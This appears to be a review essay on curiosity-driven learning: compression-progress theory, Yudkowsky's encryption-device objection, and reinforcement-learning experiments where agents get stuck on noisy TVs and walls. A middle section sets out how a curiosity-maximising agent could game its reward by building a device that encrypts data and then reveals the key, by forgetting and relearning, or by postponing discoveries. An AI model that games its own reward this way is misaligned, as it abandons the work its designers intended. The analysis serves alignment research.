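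In all three systems, the average remaining progress shrank towards zero as the stagnation grew, and it was greater under the Algorithmic Prior than under the Length Prior. Contrary to the theory, further progress remained possible under the Speed Prior. Its penalty is mild at this scale, only about 17 bits for even the slowest program. In Rule 110, the Speed Prior differed little from the Algorithmic Prior because no programs there are very fast.

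The simulations support the general trend, but they are a weak test of the theorems. They measure stagnation in steps, and the theorems imply no particular rate of decline for that measure. Some decline would also appear in any experiment with a time limit, because an output that has gone 90,000 steps without a drop has at most 10,000 left. The programs are so short that few savings are possible. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran every program, which gave them the true profile for each output, whereas a learner knows only the programs it has found.

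### Data that only look random

The difference between a program that exists and one that a learner can find is largest for pseudorandom data. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from coin flips. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. So no efficient program can guess the string's next bit noticeably better than chance. Such generators exist if one-way functions exist.

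One practical design encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the secret key. Suppose a 256-bit key produces a million bits this way. Anyone who has the key can write a program of perhaps a few thousand bits that prints them quickly, so *K*ʳ falls from a million to a few thousand at a modest running time. Time-bounded complexity limits how long the program may run, but it doesn't count the time needed to find the program. A learner without the key would have to search through about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, so its own code stays at a million bits.

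Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that avoids this problem. Among the programs *P* that run within a time limit, they choose the one that minimises

length of *P* + expected value of log₂ 1/*P*(*X*),

where *P*(*X*) is the probability that the program gives to the data *X*. The length of the chosen program is the data's "epiplexity", the structure that an observer with this much computation can extract. The remaining bits are the "time-bounded entropy", which is the part that looks random to the observer. The expected value is an average over everything the source might produce, so a program gains almost nothing from having one particular key written into it.

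Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an efficient observer, the output of a pseudorandom generator has almost the highest possible time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Shannon entropy, which ignores limits on computation, would be only 256 bits for a million-bit string generated from a 256-bit key. Because the string has so little epiplexity, a curious agent without the key is right to lose interest in it, as it would in static.

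They also trained language models on three cellular automata. Each model saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 updates. The models learned Rule 15 almost at once, improved slowly on Rule 54, and made no progress on Rule 30. All three rules are equally short and determine the final row exactly, so a predictor that could carry out the 48 updates would make no mistakes.

Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity roughly by the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss, which is close to the total compression progress over a training run. The area is small for Rule 15, where the loss falls quickly and then stays flat, and for Rule 30, where the loss never falls. Of the three rules, only Rule 54 would hold a curious agent's interest for long.

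Another experiment with Rule 54 shows how early results can mislead. One kind of model predicted the final row directly, while another worked through the intermediate rows. With little computation, the step-by-step model did worse. Above a certain amount, it suddenly did better and the total code length dropped sharply, probably because the model had learned to apply the rule itself. An agent that compared the two methods early on would have given up the one that later did better. Finzi and colleagues consider such cases uncommon in natural data.

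### How far this helps a real learner

Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that agents should track when they last made substantial progress on each task and prefer the tasks with the most recent progress. This advice is attractive because the agent already has the information. Other signals take more compute to obtain. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), for example, neither of the two ways of estimating epiplexity naturally provides a signal for each batch of training data with little compute.

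The theorems apply to one fixed string, but a learner's history keeps changing. A student who gave up on a physics book and has since learned calculus should probably try the book again, even though her record shows only a long period without progress. In Herrmann and Schmidhuber's terms, her new knowledge makes a new string with a new profile, so her old record is weak evidence about the new profile.

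A record of past progress can't be used to predict progress on things the agent has never tried. In Schmidhuber's world of red and blue boxes, an agent in front of an unopened box has only the colour to go by. Herrmann and Schmidhuber reply that using such knowledge amounts to choosing a better prior, so an agent that recognises a mathematical proof can expect a longer series of discoveries than one that recognises noise. This is reasonable, but it means that the hardest part of the forecast comes from what the agent knows about the subject, which their three priors leave out. They are also unwilling to take that knowledge from language models, because a machine may not learn from the same things a person does.

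In *Position*, the January version of the paper, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) call the link between past and future progress "highly sensitive to the underlying distribution of objects". They suspect that curious agents would do better in nature than under the three priors. In biology or meteorology, each discovery seems to uncover new puzzles, so a long history of progress should predict future progress better than the most recent success alone. Nobody has yet specified a prior with this property. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also warn that machine-generated data may allow some early progress and then no more, in which case an agent that relied on its early success would waste its effort.

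Some evidence from large models suggests that recent progress is a useful guide to future progress in practice. Finzi and colleagues discuss Adaptive Data Optimization, a method that tracks the loss on different parts of a training set and draws more data from the parts where it is falling faster. Language models with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way did better on later tests than models trained on uniform samples of the whole set. Because the method uses how fast the loss is falling, its success does not support the theorems' more specific claim that the time since the last discovery matters but the size of that discovery does not.

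## What maximising compression progress would bring about: arguments and thought experiments

An agent could avoid most of this forecasting problem by arranging to receive data it is certain to compress later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, used this idea to argue against compression progress as a goal. By his account, Schmidhuber told the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York that gain in compression was the best goal anyone could give an AI, because it would lead the AI to do science and create art. Yudkowsky says he replied from the audience that the AI could make more compression progress with a device that encrypts a regular stream of 1s and 0s, shows the AI the result, and then reveals the key.

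### What Schmidhuber proposed

Yudkowsky was still telling this story in 2016, but the written sources from around 2009 don't confirm his version of the proposal. The New Atlantis (2009), which live-blogged the talk, describes a theory of human curiosity, art and humour, and mentions no goal for AI. The post includes no audience questions either, but the blogger wrote it during the talk, so this is weak evidence about what came afterwards.

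Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an online article that sets out Yudkowsky's wider argument, attributes to Schmidhuber the even larger claim that all human value reduces to compressing sensory information. Schmidhuber's 2008 paper contradicts this, since it excludes pleasures such as a hot bath on a cold day from its account.

In the appendix to the 2008 paper, Schmidhuber defines "optimal pure curiosity behavior" as choosing the actions that maximise the expected sum of intrinsic rewards over the rest of the agent's life, with no external reward. He says the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help, could pursue this goal.

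### Adding up the reward

The derivation that follows comes from neither Schmidhuber nor Yudkowsky, but it needs only a little algebra. Let *C*(*t*) be the number of bits the agent needs for its whole record at step *t*. A new observation arrives and adds *c*(*t*+1) bits under the old compressor, which is its cost when first seen. The agent then learns, and its code length becomes *C*(*t*+1). Schmidhuber's reward for the step is therefore

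*r*(*t*+1) = *C*(*t*) + *c*(*t*+1) − *C*(*t*+1).

In the earlier example, that is 4,000 + 400 − 4,200, or 200 bits. Adding up the rewards over a life of *T* steps cancels every code length in between:

total reward = *C*(0) + [*c*(1) + *c*(2) + … + *c*(*T*)] − *C*(*T*).

*C*(0) is the size of the agent's initial compressor, which it can't change. Apart from this constant, the total is the sum of the observations' code lengths when first seen, minus the final code length. The agent therefore does best with data that need a long code when they arrive but a short one in the end.

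Suppose the agent receives a billion bits and already knows how the cipher works. The key has 256 bits, and "a billion 1s" takes about 50 bits to write down.

| What arrives | Cost when first seen | Final code length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 1 billion | 1 billion | 0 |
| Plain 1s, a pattern the agent knows | about 50 | about 50 | 0 |
| Encrypted 1s, with no key | 1 billion | 1 billion | 0 |
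| The key, then encrypted 1s | about 300 | about 300 | 0 |
| Encrypted 1s, then the key | 1 billion | about 300 | almost 1 billion |

The agent can't break the cipher, so the encrypted 1s look random until the key arrives. The device can then pick a new key and start again. The device has to pick each key itself, because an agent that chose the key would have it in its record of past actions and could compress the stream to almost nothing when it first saw it.

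No other source of data could yield much more reward. If the agent never uses more than one bit to encode each bit it receives, its total reward is at most the number of bits received plus the size of its first compressor. The device comes within a few hundred bits of that limit in every round. At 10⁵ bits per second, Schmidhuber's estimate for a human life, a round of a billion bits takes just under three hours.

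Science brings much less reward than the device. The law of gravity saved the astronomer 7,500 of the 10,000 bits in her record of a planet's positions. But the next 10,000 bits of positions take only 2,500 bits to store when they arrive, because the law already predicts the rest, so they bring no reward. She needs a new law for every new reward, while the agent with the device needs only a new key. Schmidhuber expected curiosity to give way to other drives once an environment held nothing more to learn, but an environment that contains the device never reaches that point.

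### Forgetting, postponing and starting badly

Under the formula for total reward, an agent also gains nothing by forgetting the rule behind the alternating 1,000-bit string and relearning it from the same data. It loses 979 bits of reward when it forgets the rule and regains them when it relearns it.

Forgetting does increase total compression progress if new data arrive before the agent relearns the rule. Suppose a second alternating string appears after the agent has forgotten the rule. The agent needs 1,000 bits to encode it, instead of one or two, and relearning the rule shrinks both strings together from 2,000 bits to about 22. The agent lost 979 bits of progress by forgetting and gained 1,978 by relearning, for a net gain of 999. An agent that remembered the rule would have gained nothing from the second string.

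To use this trick, the agent must control its own memory. In the 2008 design, the compressor learns by itself and the rest of the agent only chooses actions, so the agent normally couldn't decide to forget. A Gödel machine might, because it can rewrite any part of its code. The trick is easier still if the designer ignores losses. Schmidhuber's main text gives a reward whenever the agent saves bits and mentions no penalty for losing them. His appendix suggests using the plain difference as the reward, which would be negative after forgetting, but it allows other functions. If the designer sets negative rewards to zero, the agent can forget and relearn one string forever, gaining a reward of 979 bits each time.

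An agent can also earn more by postponing a discovery. If it sees a thousand alternating strings before it notices the rule, it earns nearly a million bits at once, while an agent that notices after the first string earns 979 bits and then almost nothing. Discounting limits how long it should wait. With one string per step and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the best time to discover the rule is after about 100 steps. Schmidhuber's definition of pure curiosity has no discounting, so the ideal agent would wait until shortly before the end of its life. It may have no way to stop its compressor from learning, but it can choose to look at the clue last. The encryption device works for the same reason, since the agent earns nothing from the key if it sees the key first.

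An agent with a bad first compressor can earn reward from noise, such as the flips of a fair coin. If it expects heads 99% of the time, it uses an average of 3.33 bits to encode each flip. If it corrects its estimate to 50% after 1,000 flips, it can re-encode them in about 2,330 fewer bits, and it is rewarded for that saving. Agents don't choose their first compressor, so this matters mainly to designers who compare agents by total reward, because the agent with the highest total may simply have started with the worst beliefs.

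Schmidhuber would not want to rule out manufacturing puzzles altogether. He describes curiosity as the desire to "create or discover" regular data, and a composer who invents a new kind of melody creates such data. The formula does not depend on whether someone found or made the data, or on whether the pattern is true of anything else. A rule against manufactured data would therefore exclude music as well as the device.

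### When the seed is worth finding

Steve Rayhawk raised nearly the same objection in 2009, in a private communication that Looks (2010) reports and analyses in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*. In Rayhawk's version, a pseudorandom generator turns an *n*-bit seed into a sequence of 2ⁿ bits. The agent doesn't know the seed but can get access to it. Once it does, it can store the sequence in about *n* bits instead of 2ⁿ, and increasing *n* can make the saving arbitrarily large. This is essentially Yudkowsky's device, because a common way to encrypt a message is to combine it with the output of such a generator, and a message of all 1s adds no information.

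Looks shows that the saving depends on how the agent scores programs. If only a program's length counts, the agent gains nothing from the seed, because a short program can try every possible seed and keep the one that reproduces the start of the sequence. Storing that start takes about as many bits as storing the seed, so the agent could already describe the whole sequence about as briefly without the seed.

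Schmidhuber's other measure adds the logarithm of the running time. Trying every seed takes about *n* × 2ⁿ steps, while printing the sequence from a known seed takes about 2ⁿ, so knowing the seed saves only about log₂ *n* bits. For a 30-bit seed, which gives a sequence of about a billion bits, the saving is about five bits. By the same reasoning, knowing Yudkowsky's 256-bit key would save roughly 230 bits, because trying 2²⁵⁶ keys takes so much longer than printing a billion bits, but that saving is still tiny compared with a billion.

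These results would protect only an ideal agent. Looks points out that Schmidhuber's principle is meant for agents with limited computation, and such agents can't try every seed if the seed is long. A 30-bit seed would be too short, because an ordinary computer could try all of the roughly one billion seeds, but 256 bits is far more than enough.

### What people find interesting

Looks concludes that compression progress of this kind would be "very uninteresting to most people". This is weaker evidence against Schmidhuber's account of human curiosity than it seems, because nobody can memorise a billion bits of static or decrypt them in her head. A person in front of the device therefore makes no compression progress, and the theory correctly predicts boredom. Machines may differ from people here, although Herrmann and Schmidhuber think that general intelligences might one day share an idea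 of what is interesting.

A better test would use a code that people can work out. Someone who has memorised 149162536496481100 as eighteen random digits will probably be pleased to learn that it is the squares of the numbers from 1 to 10 written in a row. This fits the theory, but the theory also predicts that she would be just as pleased by the hundredth such number if it followed a new rule and saved as many bits, which seems doubtful.

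The objection is stronger as a prediction about machines. A computer can store the static and decrypt it, so it would earn enormous rewards for discoveries no person cares about. Looks therefore proposes weighted compression progress, which gives no weight to progress on pseudorandom sequences but some to progress on books or pictures of faces. He believes human curiosity already works this way. He thinks people care about faces and relationships before they start compressing anything, and that even music and mathematics grow out of bodily experience. He admits the weighted principle is less elegant than Schmidhuber's.

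The weighting would have to be designed very carefully, because the device can encrypt faces too. A thousand copies of a familiar face, each encrypted under a new key, take many bits to encode when they arrive and very few after decryption. Weighting data by what they turn out to be rewards the agent for this trick, while weighting them by how they look on arrival gives no reward for a real discovery in data that first looked like noise. The weights would also largely determine what counts as worth learning, and the compression formula doesn't supply them.

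Looks's second caveat concerns how people discount future rewards. Experiments suggest that people and many animals value a reward *r* that is *t* steps away at close to *r*/(1 + *t*), instead of the standard *r*γᵗ. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting. Suppose a viewer can save 6 bits by looking at one part of a painting now, or 10 bits by waiting one step to look at another. The second option is worth 10/2, or 5, so she takes the first. Ten steps earlier, the two options were worth 6/11 and 10/12, or about 0.55 and 0.83, so she planned to wait. With the standard formula, she might prefer either option, but her preference would not change merely because the choice was closer.

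In Schmidhuber's theory, a viewer should look over a painting in the order that gives the most pleasure overall. Looks argues that a hyperbolic discounter can't do this, because she will keep taking quick rewards first. He suggests that people get the most from works that control the pace, such as films in a cinema, where nobody can skip to the ending, even if a more patient viewer could get more from something else. The idea is plausible, but Looks offers no experiment to support it, and plenty of people who could turn to the last page of a detective novel don't.

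The caveat also barely changes the forecast for machines. Designers can give a machine any form of discounting, and an impatient agent would only need a device with shorter rounds. At 10⁵ bits per second, revealing a key every ten seconds uses about 300 of every million bits.

### Complexity of value

Yudkowsky (2011), in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, uses Schmidhuber's proposal as an example in a larger argument. He writes that when people first hear about the problem of making a superintelligent AI turn out well, they often propose a simple design as a full solution. He recommends having the AI learn human values in detail instead. Schmidhuber and Looks were two of the three editors of the volume in which the paper appeared.

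Arbital starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures value for their own sake. The list includes life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, and adventure and novelty. Compression progress might account for knowledge and novelty, and perhaps some beauty, but it has no obvious connection with justice.

Someone could answer that an agent would still promote the other things as a means to compression. Arbital's response to arguments of this kind is to look for a better means. An agent that cares only about happiness might give people a little more freedom if that is all it can do, because freedom makes them happier. With more power, it would do better to fill the world with brains set to maximum happiness, and it would no longer have a reason to promote freedom. Similarly, an agent that maximises compression progress may do science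 when it has few options, because that is its best way to save bits, but it will stop when it can build the device.

Arbital also argues that any simple summary of human values is unlikely to succeed, because most strings of a thousand bytes have no short description. It says that fewer than one in 1,024 can be shortened by ten bytes, but that figure is about right for ten bits. For ten bytes, the fraction is below one in 10²³. Even the corrected figure proves little, because human values are not a random string. Before Newton, tables of planetary positions also looked like long lists of separate facts. Arbital concedes that it has no general proof that all simple proposals fail. The counting argument is a reason to be suspicious of any new simple proposal, but the device is much better evidence against compression progress.

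Arbital adds that value is fragile, so an AI with 95% of the right definition may produce none of the value. This is a serious problem for Looks's weights, because if a designer mistakenly gives some worthless kind of data a positive weight, a powerful agent could build its device around that data. The argument depends on the agent's power, since a curious robot that spends a few hours in a simple laboratory world is unlikely to find the mistake, let alone exploit it.

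### Replies to the device

Thomas Kwa found the idea that compression has value in itself intuitively attractive, and suggested that the device reveals a failure of embedded agency rather than a flaw in that idea. An embedded agent is part of the world it is trying to understand, so it can change what it will later observe. Perhaps Schmidhuber's formula works only for a learner that can't choose the patterns it finds, just as a physicist can't choose the laws of nature.

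This reply would be convincing if the agent had altered its stored reward or tampered with its record, but an agent using the device does neither. Its record is accurate, its compressor has improved, and the saving is exactly what the formula measures. The agent only needs to be able to influence what it sees, which it also needs for doing experiments. A designer could try to reward progress only on data that the agent didn't cause, but that would also exclude data from experiments, such as the collisions physicists produce in a particle collider.

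Another reply is that nobody has to build an agent with curiosity as its only drive. In his web summary, Schmidhuber gives the sum of intrinsic and external reward as an example, but adding the two is not enough to keep the agent working. Suppose a completed task gives a reward of 1, and the designer weights curiosity so that a discovery of 1,000 bits gives 0.1. At 10⁵ bits per second, the device then gives 10 every second, and the agent has no reason to return to its tasks.

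Capping the curiosity reward solves this. If the agent can earn at most 0.1 an hour from curiosity, the device can't be worth more to it than the task. The device may still be the easiest way to collect that 0.1, in which case the agent's curiosity is harmless but useless. Reducing the weight on curiosity to zero by the end of training avoids the problem in the finished agent. Designers can also rely on the agent being unable to build the device, and in nature nobody supplies encrypted 1s followed by their keys. But this protection disappears once an agent can write and run programs, because the device takes only a few lines of code. The objection therefore matters little when curiosity is a training signal for limited agents, but it is a serious reason not to make curiosity the goal of a capable agent.

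Kwa also thought that compression might be valuable in itself, though less so than other things he cares about. He took Yudkowsky's main point to be that it is hard to imagine what maximises a quantity. The device is consistent with Kwa's view of compression. Similarly, most people think friendship is good in itself without wanting the universe filled with whatever scores highest on some formula for friendship.

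A single round of the device is a problem even for the modest view. If saving bits has some value in itself, then a machine that learns one key and discovers that a billion bits of static were all 1s has made the world a little better, and by this measure has done far more good than the astronomer who saved 7,500 bits with the law of gravity. Hardly anyone would agree. A defender could say that only understanding of the real world counts, or only understanding of things that matter, but then the value no longer depends on the number of bits. The New Atlantis's blogger made a related complaint about art during Schmidhuber's talk, writing that simple equations for fractals may lie behind a Jackson Pollock painting, but people are in awe of the painting, not the equations.

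## Experiments in which curious agents were trapped by noise

The encryption device is a thought experiment about rewarding progress. Most experimenters have instead used prediction-error curiosity, in which the reward equals the error in the agent's latest prediction. Plain static is enough to trap an agent with this reward.

### Why the reward from static never runs out

Suppose a pixel turns black (0) or white (1) at random at every step, and the agent's reward is the squared difference between its guess and the result. If it guesses *q*, the expected reward is

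½*q*² + ½(1 − *q*)² = 0.25 + (*q* − 0.5)².

Learning can remove only the second term. The best guess is 0.5, where the error stays at 0.25. For a pixel that is always white, the error also starts at 0.25 if the agent first guesses 0.5, but it falls to zero as the guess moves towards 1.

Suppose the agent is near a television with 100 random pixels and an unfamiliar room with 1,000 learnable ones. The first look at the room brings a reward of 250, while each look at the television brings 25. If every look halves the room's error, the fifth brings less than 16, and from then on the television is the better choice. Walking 20 steps down a familiar corridor to another new room would not be worthwhile, because the walk and four looks at the room would bring about 469, while 24 steps in front of the television bring 600.

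Surprise measured in bits has the same flaw. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) points out that the average reward then settles at the entropy of the next outcome, which is zero only if that outcome is certain.

### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues imagined an agent that is rewarded for its prediction errors and is watching leaves move in a breeze. It can't predict where each leaf will be, so it stays curious about the leaves, although they have no effect on it. Schmidhuber had proposed in 1991 to reward improvement in prediction instead, but Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure that. They kept the reward for errors and changed what the agent predicts.

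Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module first uses a neural network, the encoder, to turn each image *s* into a list of numbers φ(*s*), called features. An inverse model looks at the features of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. A forward model takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features. The reward is the forward model's error,

*r* = (η/2) ‖φ̂(*s*ₜ₊₁) − φ(*s*ₜ₊₁)‖²,

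where φ̂ is the prediction and η sets the scale. Training the inverse model also trains the encoder. To work out that the agent turned left, the inverse model needs to know how the walls shifted, but the leaves are no help, so the encoder has no incentive to record them. The forward model then never has to predict them.

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in VizDoom, a 3-D game with nine rooms, where the agent's only reward was 1 for finding a vest. Starting 270 steps away by the best route, an agent without curiosity failed, while the curious agent learned to find the vest every time. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in two runs out of three. They then replaced 40% of the image with white noise. The curious agent still got a perfect score from the nearer starting point, but a version that predicted pixels did much worse than it had without the noise.

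In Super Mario Bros., an agent whose only reward was curiosity got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies. Pathak and colleagues suggest it learned this because an agent that dies early sees little of the game and soon has nothing left to be curious about. The agent never got past a pit 38% of the way through the level, which takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump.

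### From video games to a maze with a television

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone, with no reward from the score, in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. They also removed the signal that a game had ended, because that signal can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, an agent rewarded only for staying alive can score highly.

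Agents that used the module's features outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents that used features from a network with fixed random weights did so in 70%. A Mario agent that learned from 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies eventually became so long that the game emulator broke down.

Random play is easy to beat, but in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse. Burda and colleagues also suspect that the good results came partly from the games themselves, because designers arrange games so that players who look for new things make progress. In Bowling, a curious agent outplayed agents that had trained on the score. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards* suggests that it was attracted to the scoreboard, which flashes unpredictably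 after a strike. If so, the agent bowled well because of the same attraction to unpredictability that keeps other agents watching static.

Burda and colleagues saw no agent get stuck on noise in the games, so they built an environment to provoke it. They used a 3-D maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 in the room farthest from the start. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, while agents that also had curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features, but some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently when given enough time.

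The television therefore delayed these agents but didn't trap all of them permanently. The task reward may explain why, since an agent that happened to reach the goal had a reason to go back. An agent rewarded only for curiosity is less likely to escape. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018) explain in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent can't predict the next channel even after it has seen every programme. With eight equally likely channels, every switch still gives the agent three bits of surprise.

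### Agents that fired at walls

In the experiments Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) report in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, agents lingered at walls. People sometimes cite the paper for agents that lingered at a screen, but the agent with a remote control that it describes is only a thought experiment.

These agents searched randomly generated 3-D mazes and carried a gadget that fired a laser-like beam. The agent with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module learned to keep firing until it ran out of ammunition. In a test without any task reward, it visited an average of 72 squares of the maze. An agent with the same learning algorithm but no curiosity, and so no goal at all, visited 191.

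Removing the gadget did not help the curious agent much. It covered 87 squares, while the other agent covered 217. It tended to stay close to walls with varied textures, and Savinov and colleagues suspect this was because a single movement there could change its view the most. When the task reward was hard to find, the two agents did about equally well, reaching the goal roughly once per two-minute episode.

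In one respect, this is better evidence than the television maze. Burda and colleagues added the television to make curiosity fail, while firing was one of the simulator's standard actions, and Savinov and colleagues were not looking for an action that would cause trouble. Savinov and colleagues also averaged over 30 runs, while many experiments in this field use three.

### State noise and action noise

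Hou and colleagues distinguish a television that is already on from one that the agent can switch on itself. The first is state noise, randomness that is present in the scene anyway. The second is action noise, which the agent sets off by its own action. They write the next observation as

*o*′ = *g*(*s*′, *a*) + ε,

where *g* is the part that follows from the new state *s*′ and the action *a*, and ε is the noise.

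If the noise ε has the same distribution wherever the agent goes and whatever it does, it adds the same average amount to every reward and leaves the best action unchanged. But it can still make that action hard to find. Suppose the noise contributes about 100 to each reward, give or take 10, and a new room adds 5. The agent may need dozens of visits to detect the difference. This is probably why Pathak and colleagues' pixel-predicting agent did badly, even though its actions couldn't increase the noise.

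Static in one corner of a maze is worse, because the agent can go there and stay. With action noise, an agent that carries the remote control doesn't even need to go anywhere. The inverse model also fails to filter out action noise. Suppose the agent presses the button and the picture changes from a football match to a cookery programme. To infer the button press, the inverse model has to detect that change. But the encoder processes each image separately, so the change is detectable only if football and cookery have different features. The encoder therefore learns to record which programme is on, and the forward model, which has to predict the next programme, is wrong at almost every press.

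In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (2021), Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues tested an agent rewarded for prediction errors in small grid worlds of four and six rooms. The agent explored well until they gave it a television to switch, after which it explored little.

Jarrett and colleagues compared several kinds of noise in the same maze. They tested BYOL-Explore, an agent that seeks errors in its predictions of learned features and had achieved superhuman scores on difficult Atari games. The agent had to get past four blocks and could see only the 5 × 5 grid of squares around it.

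| Noise in the maze | Kind | What BYOL-Explore did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Got past all four blocks |
| The blocks move at random | State noise | Rarely got beyond the second block |
| Random pixels cover a quarter of the frames | State noise | Did even worse |
| Random pixels appear when the agent chooses to do nothing | Action noise | Chose to do nothing, endlessly |

Jarrett and colleagues also found traps in ordinary games, where Burda and colleagues had seen none. In Bank Heist, nobody can predict where a new bank will appear or a bomb will explode. BYOL-Explore soon stopped making progress there, even when it also received the game's score as a reward.

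Montezuma's Revenge, a game of dungeon rooms often used to test exploration, is largely deterministic, but experimenters often add "sticky actions", which make the controller sometimes repeat the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. If this happens 10% of the time, a pixel that would be black after one action and white after the other has an unavoidable squared error of 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. Few pixels depend on a single step in the middle of a room, but in a doorway the next image shows either the current room or the adjoining one, so much of the screen may be uncertain. With sticky actions and no reward from the score, BYOL-Explore stopped discovering rooms almost at once.

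### Getting stuck without noise

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists several causes of high prediction error: static, too few similar training examples, a predictor that lacks information or is too simple for the problem, and training that fails to find the best solution the predictor could represent. Only a lack of examples makes a large error a good reason to explore.

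The agents that fired at walls had predictors that were too weak. Savinov and Lillicrap write that the result of a shot should be predictable in theory, but that predicting it apparently takes more knowledge of physics than a standard agent has. Shooting a wall it can't model is as rewarding to the agent as watching static. A better predictor would end the attraction to the wall, but not to a television with random channels.

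An agent can also get stuck because its reward runs out while there is still plenty to discover. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that starts every episode between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, happens to turn east, and explores all of the east maze. The other half of the west maze is still new, but the corridors leading to it no longer bring any reward, and the agent has probably forgotten the route. Ecoffet and colleagues call this detachment. They compare the agent to someone searching a house with a narrow flashlight beam, who gets lost once the beam falls on nothing new.

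A second problem is called derailment. Agents find new places partly by taking random actions, but these actions can also keep them from getting back to those places. If a route takes 100 exact steps and the agent has a 5% chance of making a random mistake at each step, it completes the route about once in 170 attempts. With a 1% chance, it succeeds 37% of the time.

Pathak and colleagues saw a similar failure in Mario. An agent trained on the first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third. After further training on the third level with curiosity as its only reward, it averaged 98. The agent had reached a point it couldn't get past and everything before that point was familiar, so it received almost no reward. Its policy slowly deteriorated, which they compare to boredom.

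A reward for progress would not prevent detachment, because an agent makes almost no prediction errors in a familiar corridor and so can make almost no progress there. Go-Explore addresses detachment by keeping an archive of the places it has reached, returning to one of them without exploring on the way, and exploring from there. It averaged about 43,800 points on Montezuma's Revenge without game-specific knowledge, while the best curious agents at the time averaged around 11,500.

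This is stronger evidence for the method than for the diagnosis. Go-Explore trained in a deterministic version of the game, where returning to an earlier position is much easier, and this could account for some of the gain. Ecoffet and colleagues presented detachment and derailment as a hypothesis, and so did *First return, then explore* (2020) a year later.

### From small worlds to capable agents

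Researchers still study the problem in very small worlds. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a grid of 900 cells, half of which show random pixels. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares an agent trained to reach a goal with one that uses Random Network Distillation, a curiosity reward designed in 2018 to resist noise. The curious agent spent two to four times as long in the room with the television, but its success rate fell by only about 11%, from 90% without the television.

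These experiments are poor evidence of how often a capable agent would meet such a trap, because in most of them the experimenters added the noise themselves. The agents also learned everything from scratch, and some of the things that distracted them, such as the textured walls, would probably not distract an agent with a better predictor.

The attraction to real randomness would not disappear. As a predictor improves, its other errors shrink, so a larger share of the remaining reward comes from randomness. An agent that maximised prediction error would therefore have more reason to seek out noise as it became more capable. If it could write programs, it could produce as much noise as it needed with a random-number generator. It would do this even if it understood that it could never learn to predict the numbers, because its reward depends only on the size of the error.

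## Experiments with rewards designed to ignore noise

Schmidhuber dealt with noise by rewarding improvement, which requires comparing a learner with its earlier self. Most later researchers looked for something easier to compute. Their methods are meant to distinguish new situations from merely noisy ones using the agent's current models or memory.

### Predicting a fixed random network

Random Network Distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, does not ask the agent to predict the future. It uses two neural networks. The target has random weights that never change, and it turns each image *s* into a list of numbers *f*(*s*). The predictor learns to produce the same list from the same image. The reward is its squared error on the image *s*′ that the agent has just reached:

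*r* = ‖*f̂*(*s*′) − *f*(*s*′)‖².

The target's numbers are arbitrary, but the predictor gets better at predicting them for images similar to those it has trained on. A large error therefore suggests that the agent has seen few images like the current one.

Noise should stop producing reward because the target always gives the same output for the same image. The agent has to predict only the target's output for the television channel now on the screen, not which channel comes next. If the television has eight still pictures, the predictor learns the target's output for all eight and the reward disappears. Burda and colleagues reported that an agent with this reward beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge without human demonstrations, and occasionally finished the first level.

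A television that shows static is a harder case. A screen of 100 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible images, or about 10³⁰, so the agent practically never sees the same one twice. The error would still fall if the predictor learned how the target treats static in general, but this can take too long to help. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, tested Random Network Distillation in small grid worlds where one otherwise useless action filled about half of the next observation with random values. The noise trapped the agent. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, they added an action that replaced the game's picture with unrelated photographs, and the method was vulnerable there too. They suspect that an agent using this method can escape a trap only if the trap has few different images.

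These were all cases of action noise. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (October 2025) tested state noise. The agent had to cross a maze of four rooms, and in one room an extra coordinate took a new random value at every step, whatever the agent did. An agent using Random Network Distillation spent two to four times as long in the noisy room as an agent trained to reach a goal, and it kept spending extra time there even after it had found the goal.

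The two agents also differed in what they explored. The maze has 121 cells without the extra coordinate and 371 with it. The curious agent visited 91% of the 371, or about 338, so at least 217 of the cells it visited differed from others only in the random number. The goal-seeking agent visited 36%, or about 134.

The goal-seeking agent has no curiosity reward. At first it rates almost every place as similar to the goal, then lowers the rating of places where it searches without success. This gives it a reason to leave the noisy room, but the method needs a goal. When the experimenters gave a simplified version an unreachable goal, it explored the whole maze and then wandered at random.

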